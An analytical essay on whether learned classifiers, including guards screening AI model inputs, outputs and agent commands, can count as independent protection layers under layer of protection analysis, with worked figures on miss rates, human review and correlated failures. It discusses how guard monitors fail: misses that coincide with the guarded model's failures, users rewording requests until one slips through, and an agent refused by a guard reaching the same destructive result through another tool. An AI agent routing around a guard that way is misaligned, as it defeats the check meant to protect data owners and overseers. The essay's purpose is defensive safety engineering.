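# Can a learned classifier count as an independent protection layer?

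## What does layer of protection analysis credit, and on what conditions?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for deciding whether a hazardous industrial process has enough safeguards. Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots use it. An analyst takes one accident scenario, such as a petrol tank overflowing, estimates how often something goes wrong that could cause it, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails to act. The company compares the result with the highest frequency it is prepared to accept. If the result is higher, the company adds a safeguard or improves an existing one.

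Only safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers (IPLs) may enter the multiplication. An IPL must be specific to the hazard, independent of whatever else has failed, dependable, and open to audit. Engineers drew up these conditions with relief valves, alarms and automatic shutdowns in mind. A learned classifier is a newer kind of safeguard, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless, using rules fitted to data rather than written by hand. Some classifiers monitor physical equipment, and others screen an AI model's inputs and outputs. Their performance changes as their inputs change, which the engineers did not have to consider with relief valves.

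### Where the method came from

Several companies, including Dow, developed their own versions of LOPA in the 1990s. They were partly responding to early standards for safety instrumented systems (the sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down automatically), which would have required a minimum reliability for a given consequence with little regard for the plant's other safeguards. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that some of the originators wanted a way to show that a process was already safe enough. This is the inventors' own account, as Bridges and Dowell were the principal authors of the first LOPA textbook.

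The companies compared their methods at a 1997 conference held by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and agreed that someone should write a book. *Layer of Protection Analysis: Simplified Process Risk Assessment* appeared in 2001. A 2015 volume, *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers*, added more examples and more guidance on choosing numbers and on the management a site needs to keep those numbers accurate. Bridges and colleagues think analysts have probably performed several million LOPAs.

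### From initiating event to target

The calculation starts with an initiating event, the failure or action that starts the scenario, and its frequency per year. Each credited layer then contributes its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when a demand occurs. A demand is an occasion on which the layer has to act to prevent harm. In the simplest case:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

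Some analysts also multiply by the chance of outside conditions that the accident needs, such as an ignition source or calm weather.

Credit means the risk reduction factor that the analyst may assign to a safeguard. This factor is one divided by the safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD), so a PFD of 0.1 gives a factor of 10 and a PFD of 0.01 a factor of 100. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a November 2000 draft annex to IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety instrumented systems. The annex gives typical PFDs of 0.1 for a control loop, 0.1 for an operator answering an alarm, 0.01 for a relief valve, and between 0.5 and 1 for a person acting under stress. Under the draft, a layer must cut the risk at least tenfold to count.

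If the calculated accident frequency exceeds the target, the analyst divides the target by the frequency to get the PFD that a further safeguard must reach. This PFD usually determines the safeguard's safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 to 0.001, SIL 3 from 0.001 to 0.0001, and SIL 4 from 0.0001 to 0.00001.

All this assumes low-demand operation, in which a safeguard is mostly idle and engineers test it more often than the process needs it. Bridges and colleagues classify a layer as high-demand when demands come more than twice as often as tests, and multiplying demand frequency by PFD then gives the wrong answer. In their example, a layer has a PFD of 0.01, an annual test and ten demands a year, so the multiplication wrongly gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year.

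The calculation is wrong because a hardware fault, such as a seized valve, persists until someone finds it. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ and engineers test at intervals of T, a fault goes undiscovered for half an interval on average, so PFD = λT/2. With a PFD of 0.01 and yearly tests, λ = 2 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.02 faults a year, or one every fifty years. A layer that fails this rarely cannot let through an accident every ten years, however often the process calls on it, provided someone repairs it after the first failure. In high-demand mode, the analyst therefore drops the initiating event frequency and starts from the layer's own failure rate.

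### The four tests and the seven attributes

The guidance part of the British edition of IEC 61511 gives four tests for a protection layer, quoted in full in Chambers and Pearson's *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (2011). A layer is specific if its designers meant it to prevent or mitigate one potentially hazardous event, which may have several causes. It is independent if it has no potential for common cause failure with any other layer that the analyst credits. A common cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards for one shared reason. The standard separately requires independence from the initiating event. A layer is dependable if its design deals with both random failures (a part wears out) and systematic ones (the design was wrong from the start). It is auditable if its design makes regular validation easy, for example by a proof test.

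The draft that Frederickson reproduces is stricter on specificity, since it requires a layer designed "solely" for one event, but looser on independence, since it does not mention common cause. The later wording makes independence the hardest of the four conditions to show, because the analyst has to rule out the potential for shared failure, which a clean record does not do.

CCPS now lists seven core attributes instead. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a 2018 note from the consultancy Primatech, briefly defines each one. Based on those definitions, the two lists correspond roughly as follows.

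| Test in the standard | Nearest CCPS attributes | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Functionality | Partial. Functionality means that the layer works in real service conditions and in time to stop the event. Primatech keeps specificity as an extra criterion. |
| Independent | Independence | Same idea, and Primatech calls it the key criterion. |
| Dependable | Integrity, reliability | Close. Primatech treats integrity and dependability as one thing: the layer has the PFD that the analyst claims. Reliability adds performance to specification over a stated period. |
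| Auditable | Auditability | Same idea. |
| No counterpart | Access security, management of change | New. Access security limits who can alter the layer; management of change means formal review before anyone does. |

The two attributes in the last row concern what happens to a safeguard after the analyst approves it. They matter more for software than for a steel valve, and they may matter as much as the original four for a classifier whose owner retrains it every few months.

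### A fuel tank, worked through

In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) works through an example of a petrol storage tank that a ship fills about 50 times a year. Chambers writes from the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. His figures are typical of studies he has reviewed over 20 years, but HSE does not endorse them for use elsewhere.

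An automatic gauge measures the fuel level and signals the control room when to stop filling. The three protection layers are a high-level alarm that uses the gauge's reading and needs an operator to respond, a field operator who checks the level by separate means, and an automatic trip with its own sensor. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. An analyst may not claim a lower PFD for the gauge alarm because the gauging system does not conform to the safety standard.

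Chambers, for example, puts the chance of lining up the wrong tank at 1 in 200 fills. At 50 fills a year with nothing to stop an overflow, that gives 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 potential overflows a year, or one every four years. The three layers cut that by a factor of 1,000. He then multiplies by 0.8 for ignition and 0.03 for the still weather in which a large vapour cloud can form, to get 6 explosions per million years. The target is 0.1 per million years. Closing the gap requires a PFD of 0.017, which falls in SIL 1.

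If the gauge instead sticks at a safe level, the alarm, which reads the same gauge, stays silent while the tank overflows, so its PFD for this scenario is 1. The analyst gives the same alarm, equally well maintained, a factor of 10 against one initiating event and no credit against another, because credit applies to a safeguard in a particular scenario.

| Initiating event | Frequency per year | PFD of the gauge alarm | Explosions per million years | PFD still needed |
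|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1, counted only while filling | 1 | 3.3 | 0.030 |
| Wrong tank lined up | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.017 |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.017 |
| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.017 |
| Inlet valve fails open | 0.02, counted only while filling | 1 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| All five together | | | 21.9 | 0.0046 |

Chambers's own point is in the bottom row. No initiating event alone needs more than a SIL 1 system, but the tank faces all five, and added together they need SIL 2.

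The table also shows the effect of a wrong credit. If the analyst had given the alarm its usual 0.1 against the stuck gauge, that row would have needed a further PFD of only 0.30, and no SIL-rated system. The total would have changed much less, from 21.9 to about 19 per million years, because most of it comes from three human errors unrelated to the gauge. A false claim of independence does the most damage when the safeguard shares a cause with the main initiating event.

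### What reviewers found after Buncefield

The tank example is a simplified version of a real accident. On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel terminal in southern England and the vapour cloud exploded. Fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, since it was early on a Sunday, but the accident cost about £1 billion. A task group of regulators and industry then proposed LOPA as the common way to set the reliability of overfill protection, with assessments due by June 2007. According to a May 2008 draft from UKOPA (2008), the British pipeline operators' association, the regulator had sampled the assessments and found fundamental errors.

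*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 studies, seven of them in detail. In 11 of the 15, the credited layers were a gauge alarm and a separate high-high alarm, both of which relied on an operator to act. Only four sites had a trip that closed the valve automatically. The reviewers report that "many" studies failed to show independence between layers, but give no number. In six of the seven studies they examined closely, they question whether a credited layer was independent.

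The faults were ordinary cases of shared equipment or operators. Company B's two alarm layers ran through the same logic controller, and one of them also relied on the gauge whose failure the company had listed as an initiating event. At Company E the same operator answered both alarms, so the reviewers wanted one of the two removed. Company G listed failure of the gauging system as an initiating event and then credited that system's alarms as a layer. The reviewers' corrections to Company B's analysis raised the required risk reduction factor from about 380 to 8,000, though they also included more realistic figures for ignition and fatality. The reviewers worked from the companies' documents without visiting the sites, so some of these layers may have been better separated than they appeared. Even so, an analyst cannot claim credit for a layer without showing that it is separate.

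New guidance followed in December 2009, and the regulator asked for fresh studies from the 50 British sites with tanks in scope. Chambers and Pearson report on those studies and, again without counts, describe some of the same errors, such as crediting gauge alarms as protection against gauge failure. In one study, a second operator confirmed the first operator's gauge reading by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one failure in a million. HSE's human-factors specialists regard 0.001 as very low for a single operator, and people who work together at one site tend to make related mistakes. According to the guidance, a second check may not improve on the first at all. Other studies credited an "independent alarm" and described the detector and the alarm without saying who would respond or how the flow would stop. Some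 of the newer studies had better evidence for their numbers, but one engineer's only justification for his company's error probabilities was that they had always used them.

### What the originators say about misuse

Bridges and colleagues report several complaints from their consulting work around the world. The main one is that analysts pick PFDs from a published table, never check that the device on site achieves them, and do not maintain it well enough to sustain them. They say a layer without that maintenance deserves no credit.

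The probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers everything that has to work for the protection to happen, and the weakest part may be one that nobody thinks of as a safety device. For example, the 2001 book put the PFD of a relief valve at 0.001, and later industry data moved the likely figure to 0.01. But a relief valve usually has an isolation valve next to it, which maintenance crews close for testing and sometimes forget to reopen. Several companies found that the chance of an isolation valve wrongly left shut was between 0.01 and 0.04, even with a tag certifying that it was open. So the committee behind the 2015 book set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site proves that it does better.

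LOPA's originators say the method cannot be used if layers are not independent. The analyst then has to turn to a fault tree or event tree, which can represent shared causes explicitly. (Whether a dependent layer might still earn partial credit is a question for later.) Nor may an analyst count the same work group twice in one scenario. The originators think people seldom break the independence rule, at least on purpose, yet six of the seven British studies were questionable. The British sample is small, comes from one type of site and dates from the first years of LOPA's use there, while the originators give no counts. Both accounts may be right if the violations were unintentional. None of the British errors looks like cheating, and a shared logic controller is easy to overlook on a worksheet that gives each layer its own column.

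They also object to how often LOPA is used. The originators expected analysts to apply it to between 1 and 5 per cent of the scenarios from a hazard review, and some clients now insist on applying it to all of them. They also distrust the precision of the results. They say that each factor is uncertain by about ten times in either direction, and that the errors do not cancel because every layer depends on the same managers and maintenance budget.

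Bridges and colleagues use nuclear power as a cautionary example. Licensing calculations put the risk of a core meltdown at one per million reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for about 9,000 reactor-years, and Bridges and colleagues count eight meltdowns. They say three of those went unreported, which an outsider cannot check, but the five public ones already make the real rate several hundred times the calculated one. They conclude that any calculated risk below 1 in 10,000 per year is meaningless. Both figures in Chambers's comparison, 1 in 46,000 a year for his tank and 1 in 10 million for his target, fall below that limit, so neither is meaningful as an absolute number. LOPA can still be used as they recommend, to compare one set of safeguards with another, though it is only precise enough to distinguish a factor of 10 from a factor of 100, not from a factor of 15.

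### What a learned classifier does

A learned classifier gives each input a score, often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the input looks more like the harmful examples in its training data. The operator chooses a threshold, and an input that scores above it triggers an action, such as blocking a message, sounding an alarm or closing a valve. A harmful input that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless one that scores above it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, and that at a threshold of 0.8 the classifier misses 100 harmful cases and raises false alarms on 10 harmless ones. At 0.5 it might miss 30 and raise 80 false alarms. Changing only the threshold would then cut the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that get through, from 0.1 to 0.03. With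 a million harmless inputs a day, it would also increase false alarms from 10,000 to 80,000 a day, which would give the operator a strong reason to raise the threshold again.

A miss rate of 0.1 would just meet the tenfold minimum if it were the whole PFD, but the PFD must also cover the block, the alarm and the person who answers it, as the isolation valve showed. The relief for high-demand operation does not apply to a classifier, because its misses depend on the input, not on a part breaking. Ten demands a year at a miss rate of 0.01 therefore produce 0.1 misses a year, and a classifier that screens a busy AI model may face thousands of demands a day. The stuck gauge example points to a harder problem. When a classifier serves as a guard, screening the inputs, outputs or actions of another model, the usual initiating event is a failure of the guarded model. The PFD should then use the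 guard's miss rate on cases where the guarded model has already failed, which a test on harmful cases in general does not measure.

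## Which hazard scenarios can a classifier be said to protect against?

Specificity, the first of the four tests, ties a layer to one hazardous event. LOPA evaluates one cause and one consequence at a time. Training courses such as Aqua Energy Expo's *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023) teach this rule at the outset. An analyst therefore cannot credit "the content filter" in general, just as the alarm in the tank example got no credit when its gauge stuck. Someone first has to write down what goes wrong and how often, what harm follows, what input the filter then receives, and what has to happen next and by when.

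One scenario might be that a user asks an AI model how to make a toxic gas, the model begins to explain, and the filter ends the reply before the user has a usable step. The same request inside an uploaded image is a separate scenario, and a filter that checks only typed messages gets no credit for protecting against it.

### One miss rate for each kind of demand

A benchmark score is an average over the mix of cases its builders collected. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which 950 are common types such as threats and insults and 50 concern toxic gas. A filter misses 2 per cent of the common requests (19) and 40 per cent of the gas requests (20). Its overall miss rate is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9 per cent, which suggests a risk reduction factor of about 26. For the gas scenario the factor is 2.5, below the tenfold minimum, so the filter gets no credit for that scenario.

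Classifiers are often weakest on rare, severe hazards. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that robot datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so training under-represents the cases that matter most.

A miss in a test may also differ from a failure in the scenario. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A missed detection is hazardous only if it falls inside a defined region of interest. The tracking software loses the stopped vehicle after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more lead to a crash. The demand is therefore one stopped vehicle, and the failure is 14 consecutive misses. If misses were independent from one image to the next, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would give a PFD of 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is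 not credible because successive images show the same vehicle in the same light, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. The analyst needs to know the share of stopped vehicles that the detector misses 14 times in a row, which a per-image score does not provide.

### Detect, decide, act in time, reach a safe state

The British guidance of December 2009, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, requires a layer to have a means of detecting the hazard, deciding what to do, and acting in time to control it. A safeguard that lacks any one of these is at best an improvement to another layer. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, summarises these requirements as "detect – think – do" and notes that companies often claim credit for detection alone, as some did with their "independent alarm" after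 Buncefield.

In a safety function, a learned classifier supplies the detection and perhaps the decision. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, place a trained model between the sensors and the valve or other device that acts. They add a supervisor that can switch control to a simple backup system designed only to reach a safe state.

The fuel guidance gives the example of a tank that fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic trip takes two minutes to stop the flow, and the level rises 8 centimetres in that time, so the trip point must be at least 8 centimetres below the overfill level. An operator needs five minutes to respond to an alarm, so the alarm point is another 20 centimetres lower. A guard on an AI model must likewise act before the user reads the answer or the computer runs the command. A guard that scores a reply after delivery can help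 an investigator, but it cannot prevent the harm.

The safe state also needs defining. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, so the stop function in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) brings the robot to a balanced standing halt. A light curtain detects the person and a fail-safe controller decides whether to stop the robot, but the software that receives the stop signal runs on the robot's onboard computer, which has no safety rating.

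A reliable safety controller cannot make up for an unreliable classifier that feeds it. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), camera and lidar software feeds a SIL 3-rated safety controller that triggers the emergency stops, but the paper advises against using the camera's hazard classifier in the proposed design because it worked poorly in the field. If a controller fails once in 1,000 demands and the classifier that feeds it misses one hazard in ten, together they miss about one hazard in ten.

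Classifiers tend to fail silently. In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025), a neural network looks for people in a video feed, and the robot runs at normal speed if the network has detected nobody recently. The robot therefore gets the same command when the network misses a person as when the floor is empty. A light curtain, by contrast, stops the machine both when a person interrupts the beam and when its lamp fails.

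### What "send to human review" is worth

A classifier that only raises a flag is one part of a protection layer. The layer also needs a person who acts on the flag or an interlock, which is a device that prevents the next step until some condition holds. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* similarly treats an alarm as a chain of sensor, alarm signal, operator and output equipment. It allows a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for chains that do not meet the full safety-system standard.

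HSE's guidance on control systems gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring, 0.01 may be achievable. If a classifier misses 5 per cent of harmful cases and flags the rest for a human reviewer, and the blocking equipment never fails, the chain fails when the classifier misses a case or the reviewer errs on a flagged one.

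| What happens after a flag | Calculation | PFD | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Reviewer at HSE's best figure | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 | 0.06 | 17 |
| Reviewer at HSE's typical figure | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 | 0.145 | 7 |
| Typical reviewer who reaches half the flags in time | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| No reviewer, and the action goes ahead | 0.05 + 0.95 × 1 | 1 | 1 |

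Including the typical reviewer in the calculation lowers the classifier's risk reduction factor below the required minimum of 10. The two calculated factors above 10 cannot be credited in full, because the fuel guidance caps any instrumented protection outside the standard at 10.

HSE's figures probably overstate how reliable a content reviewer would be. They are for an operator with a written response to each alarm that HSE calls "simple, obvious and invariant", whereas a reviewer has to judge each flagged conversation afresh. Under the fuel guidance, the operator should also always be present, be well practised, and have time to observe, diagnose, plan and act. The guidance advises caution about any credit if the operator may have to consult a supervisor first. According to Chambers, HSE would not accept a claim at all where the operator has other demands on their time, as a moderator with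 a queue of thousands plainly does.

Protection depends heavily on what happens to a flagged action while it awaits review. If the system holds the action until someone approves it, an absent reviewer causes delay and the PFD stays at the classifier's 0.05. However, a reviewer clearing a backlog may approve a harmful action. If the action goes ahead while the flag waits in a queue, the flag records the action but doesn't prevent it. Evaluations that count "review" as a catch don't distinguish between these arrangements, and in one comparison of guards, counting it that way reversed the results.

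### Rare demands and constant ones

IEC 61511 calls a safety function low-demand when it has to act no more than once a year. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes LOPA as tailor-made for that mode. A guard on a popular AI service has to act far more often. If it meets 2,000 harmful requests a day and misses 5 per cent, it lets through 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. The same miss rate, a risk reduction factor of 20, would put a low-demand function in the SIL 1 band.

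Some of those requests are not demands in LOPA's sense, because the guarded model would have refused them anyway. If the model refuses 99 per cent of them, 20 demands a day remain and the guard lets one through. This assumes the guard is as effective on requests the model would answer as on those it would refuse, which is doubtful.

King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for the limit that a device's own failure rate places on accidents. For a simple safety function, the accident frequency is

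H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures, D the demand rate and T the interval between tests. King's example has λ = 0.04 a year and yearly tests, so the PFD is 0.02. A classifier that misses 2 per cent of cases has the same PFD, but its accident frequency is simply D × 0.02.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year with the hardware trip | Accidents a year with the classifier |
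|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2 |

As demands become more frequent, the hardware column levels off at the device's own failure rate, but the classifier column keeps rising and reaches 14,600 a year at 2,000 demands a day.

In high-demand mode, LOPA starts from the safety function's own failure rate, so only safeguards that act after the function fails can be credited. In King's case study, an overpressure trip on a gas drum at an oil and gas plant faces about 22 demands a year. The two relief devices behind it have a PFD of 0.01 each, a further factor of 0.2 applies, and the target is one accident in a million years. The trip may therefore fail up to 0.05 times a year, which is SIL 1. The usual low-demand calculation would have required a PFD of 0.0023 and a more expensive SIL 2 system.

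Under this method, the guard's worksheet starts with 100 misses a day, or about 4 an hour. Standards allow a SIL 1 function in high-demand mode at most 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, so the guard fails about 400,000 times as often as the limit allows. To meet the limit at this volume, it could miss only about one in 8 million harmful requests. SIL limits are for functions whose failure can injure or kill, and most answers that slip past a filter injure nobody. But the analyst then has to show what would prevent a leaked answer from leading to harm. If the company will tolerate one harmful outcome a year, the protections after the guard have to cut the risk by a factor of 36,500, which takes more than four layers that each cut it tenfold.

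Persistent users also raise the demand rate. If each rewording of a request independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, a user who tried 14 times would succeed more often than not. The required action in this scenario may need to be to suspend the account, because refusing each message leaves the user free to try again.

### Two scenarios written out

Suppliers make very different claims for cameras that stop machines. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a camera sensor with SIL 1 certification, which the company calls the first of its kind. SICK's *Visionary A-Assist* offers AI people detection for outdoor machinery as an aid to the operator, with alerts and automatic stop commands. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot cell that worked in a real factory, but presents its safety monitor as a research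 prototype. A neural network estimates from three-dimensional scans how much of two zones is occupied. The robot stops if the figure exceeds 0.1 per cent in the stop zone, and slows to 70 per cent of normal speed if it exceeds 0.1 per cent in a surrounding band 0.3 to 0.6 metres wide.

Guards on software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands, are at an earlier stage. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a database-pruning command that is unsafe only because a backup condition has failed. A guard that learned to recognise harmful conversations may classify the command as ordinary. The paper proposes keeping such guards as a supplement and adding several different validators, whose signed votes determine whether a command runs.

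| | Camera at a robot cell | Guard on a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | A worker enters without pausing the robot | The agent tries to prune a database that has no usable backup |
| Consequence | The arm crushes the worker | Permanent loss of data |
| Demand | A person is in the stop zone while the arm moves | The command reaches the guard |
| Detect | The network finds the zone occupied | The guard reads the command and the state of the backup |
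| Decide | Stop above 0.1 per cent occupancy | Refuse if the backup check fails |
| Act in time | Brakes stop the arm within a fraction of a second | The database waits for approval before it runs the command |
| Safe state | Arm stationary | Data intact, and no other route open to the agent |

A person walking at 1.6 metres a second crosses the robot's slow-down band in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, so the robot's guard has no time for human review. The agent's guard can usually hold a command for minutes, so a reviewer could be part of that layer. The agent's guard is weaker on detection, which depends on facts outside the command, and on the safe state, because an agent that is refused may reach the same result through another tool. Kim and colleagues require that nothing can bypass a robot's safety layer when it acts, and the same condition suits an agent.

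The camera's demand rate depends on how often workers enter the cell without pausing the robot. Suppose they enter 5,000 times a year and forget to pause it once in 100 entries. That makes 50 demands a year, and a camera system with a PFD of 0.01 would fail on one of them every two years. The fuel guidance warns about operators who come to rely on an "assist" function. If the workers learn that the robot stops by itself and no longer pause it, all 5,000 entries become demands and the system fails 50 times a year at the same PFD.

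Writing a scenario down may also show that it does not need a classifier. An ordinary interlock could block pruning of any database whose last backup failed a restore test, and a light curtain could stop the robot whenever anything crosses it. Classifiers are attractive for jobs that fixed rules do badly. In Computer&Automation's *Industrial AI at SPS*, the safety-equipment maker Pilz describes a future machine that keeps running when a mobile robot enters its protected area but slows or stops for a person. That scenario can be written down, but the classifier adds a new way to fail, because the machine will keep running if a person is mistaken for a robot. Agent developers often want a guard against destructive commands that nobody thought to list. Such a guard may well prevent losses, but LOPA cannot credit it without a defined scenario.

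## Why do separately built safeguards fail on the same cases?

To pass the independence test, a guard on an AI model must be independent of the guarded model's failure and of every other credited layer. Evidence for one kind of independence is not evidence for the other. A company that buys two content filters from different suppliers has some reason to think the filters differ from each other, but it still doesn't know whether either one catches the requests that get past the model.

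### Independence from the guarded model's failure

Programmers faced this problem earlier, when they wrote code to check other code. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) ask how likely the defensive code is to fail at the same time as the code it checks. For a classifier guarding a model, the corresponding measure is the conditional miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases the model has already failed on that the classifier also lets through.

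Suppose a tester sends 10,000 harmful requests to a model, which refuses 9,900 and answers 100. The tester also runs the guard on all 10,000, and it misses 500, a miss rate of 5 per cent that suggests a risk reduction factor of 20. But the guard only matters on the 100 requests that the model answers. The factor is 20 if the guard misses 5 of those, but 2.5 if it misses 40, even though the overall miss rate is 5 per cent in both cases.

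Misses are likely to bunch together like this because a request disguised well enough to fool the model may well fool the guard too. In the tank example, the alarm that read the stuck gauge had a conditional failure rate of 1. Finding the guard's rate requires running it on the model's actual failures. This gets harder as the model improves, because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request leaves few failures to test on.

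### Two layers that each miss one case in ten

For two credited layers, the analyst needs the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that both let through. Call the individual miss rates p1 and p2, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses. A ρ of 0 means that a miss by one layer gives no information about the other, and a ρ of 1 means that they miss exactly the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula:

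joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The first term multiplies the two layers' miss rates, as LOPA ordinarily does, and the rest corrects the product for shared misses. If both layers miss 10 per cent of cases, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| ρ | Joint miss rate | Factor for the pair | Share of layer 1's misses that layer 2 also misses | Factor that layer 2 adds |
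|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 27 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 16 | 64% | 1.6 |

An analyst who multiplies the two miss rates claims a factor of 100 in every row, but the second layer reaches LOPA's tenfold minimum only in the top row. It is still worth having in the other rows, since even at ρ = 0.6 it stops 36 of every 100 cases that the first layer lets through. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a real example in this range, two language-model judges whose misses imply a ρ of about 0.4.

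When the two miss rates differ, ρ can be small even if the guard adds little protection. In the earlier example, the model fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests and the guard misses 5 per cent. If the guard misses 40 of the model's 100 failures, ρ is only 0.16, which most people would call a weak correlation, but the guard's factor has dropped from 20 to 2.5. If the guard misses all 100, it adds no protection, yet ρ is still only 0.44, the maximum for these miss rates. The conditional miss rate, which is 40 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second, is therefore the safer number to ask for.

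The formula also assumes that both layers judge the same input, which isn't true if the first layer rewrites a prompt before passing it on. And it covers only two layers, because with three or more, the pairwise correlations no longer determine the joint miss rate, which can then vary widely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

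### Common cause failure and the beta factor

Reliability engineers have dealt with shared failure for decades, mostly in hardware. A reactor's emergency cooling system, for example, might have two similar pumps, either of which can do the job. If each pump fails to start once in 100 demands, multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 10,000 demands. The real rate may be higher, because the same crew could have serviced both pumps badly or the same flood could have reached both.

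Engineers often summarise such common causes with the beta factor (β), the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. If each channel fails with probability p, joint failures happen with probability at least β × p. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites reported values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. For the two pumps, that means between 7 and 40 joint failures in 10,000 demands, compared with one if the pumps failed independently. He also cites a three-component system that needs any two components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if failures were independent, but only 5 times with a realistic allowance for common causes.

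When two layers have the same low miss rate, β and ρ are nearly equal. But it would be a mistake to use a β from the hardware tables for a pair of classifiers. Littlewood calls the data behind the hardware range scanty, and he doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Suppose that two guards each miss 10 per cent of cases and jointly miss 3.7 per cent. The developer of one guard then halves its miss rate, but only by fixing cases that the other guard already caught. The improved guard scores better on benchmarks, but the joint miss rate stays at 3.7 per cent, and the share of the improved guard's misses that the other also misses rises from 37 to 74 per cent. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood study a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but can make the programs more alike.

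### Cases that are hard for everyone

An auditor can look for a shared crew or a shared controller. But two components that share no part, supplier or designer can still fail together, because some cases are hard for both.

The argument comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made extra programs easy to write. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, consider all the programs that competent people might write for a given job. For each input, the proportion of these programs that give the wrong answer measures how difficult the input is.

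Two programs picked at random from the population, with no contact between their authors, fail independently on any single input. Across all inputs, they fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure means the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. The table applies this to two classifiers that each miss 10 per cent of harmful cases. In each row, 90 per cent of the cases are of one kind and 10 per cent are of another.

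| | Chance of missing one of the 90% | Chance of missing one of the 10% | Average miss rate | Both miss | Factor for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases equally hard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Some cases harder | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.0325 | 31 |
| Some cases defeat everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

In the middle row, both classifiers miss an easy case with probability 0.05² and a hard one with probability 0.55², so the overall chance that both miss is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.3025 = 0.0325. In general, this chance is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is never negative, so on average a pair drawn from one population does no better than if their misses were independent, and it does as well only if all cases are equally difficult.

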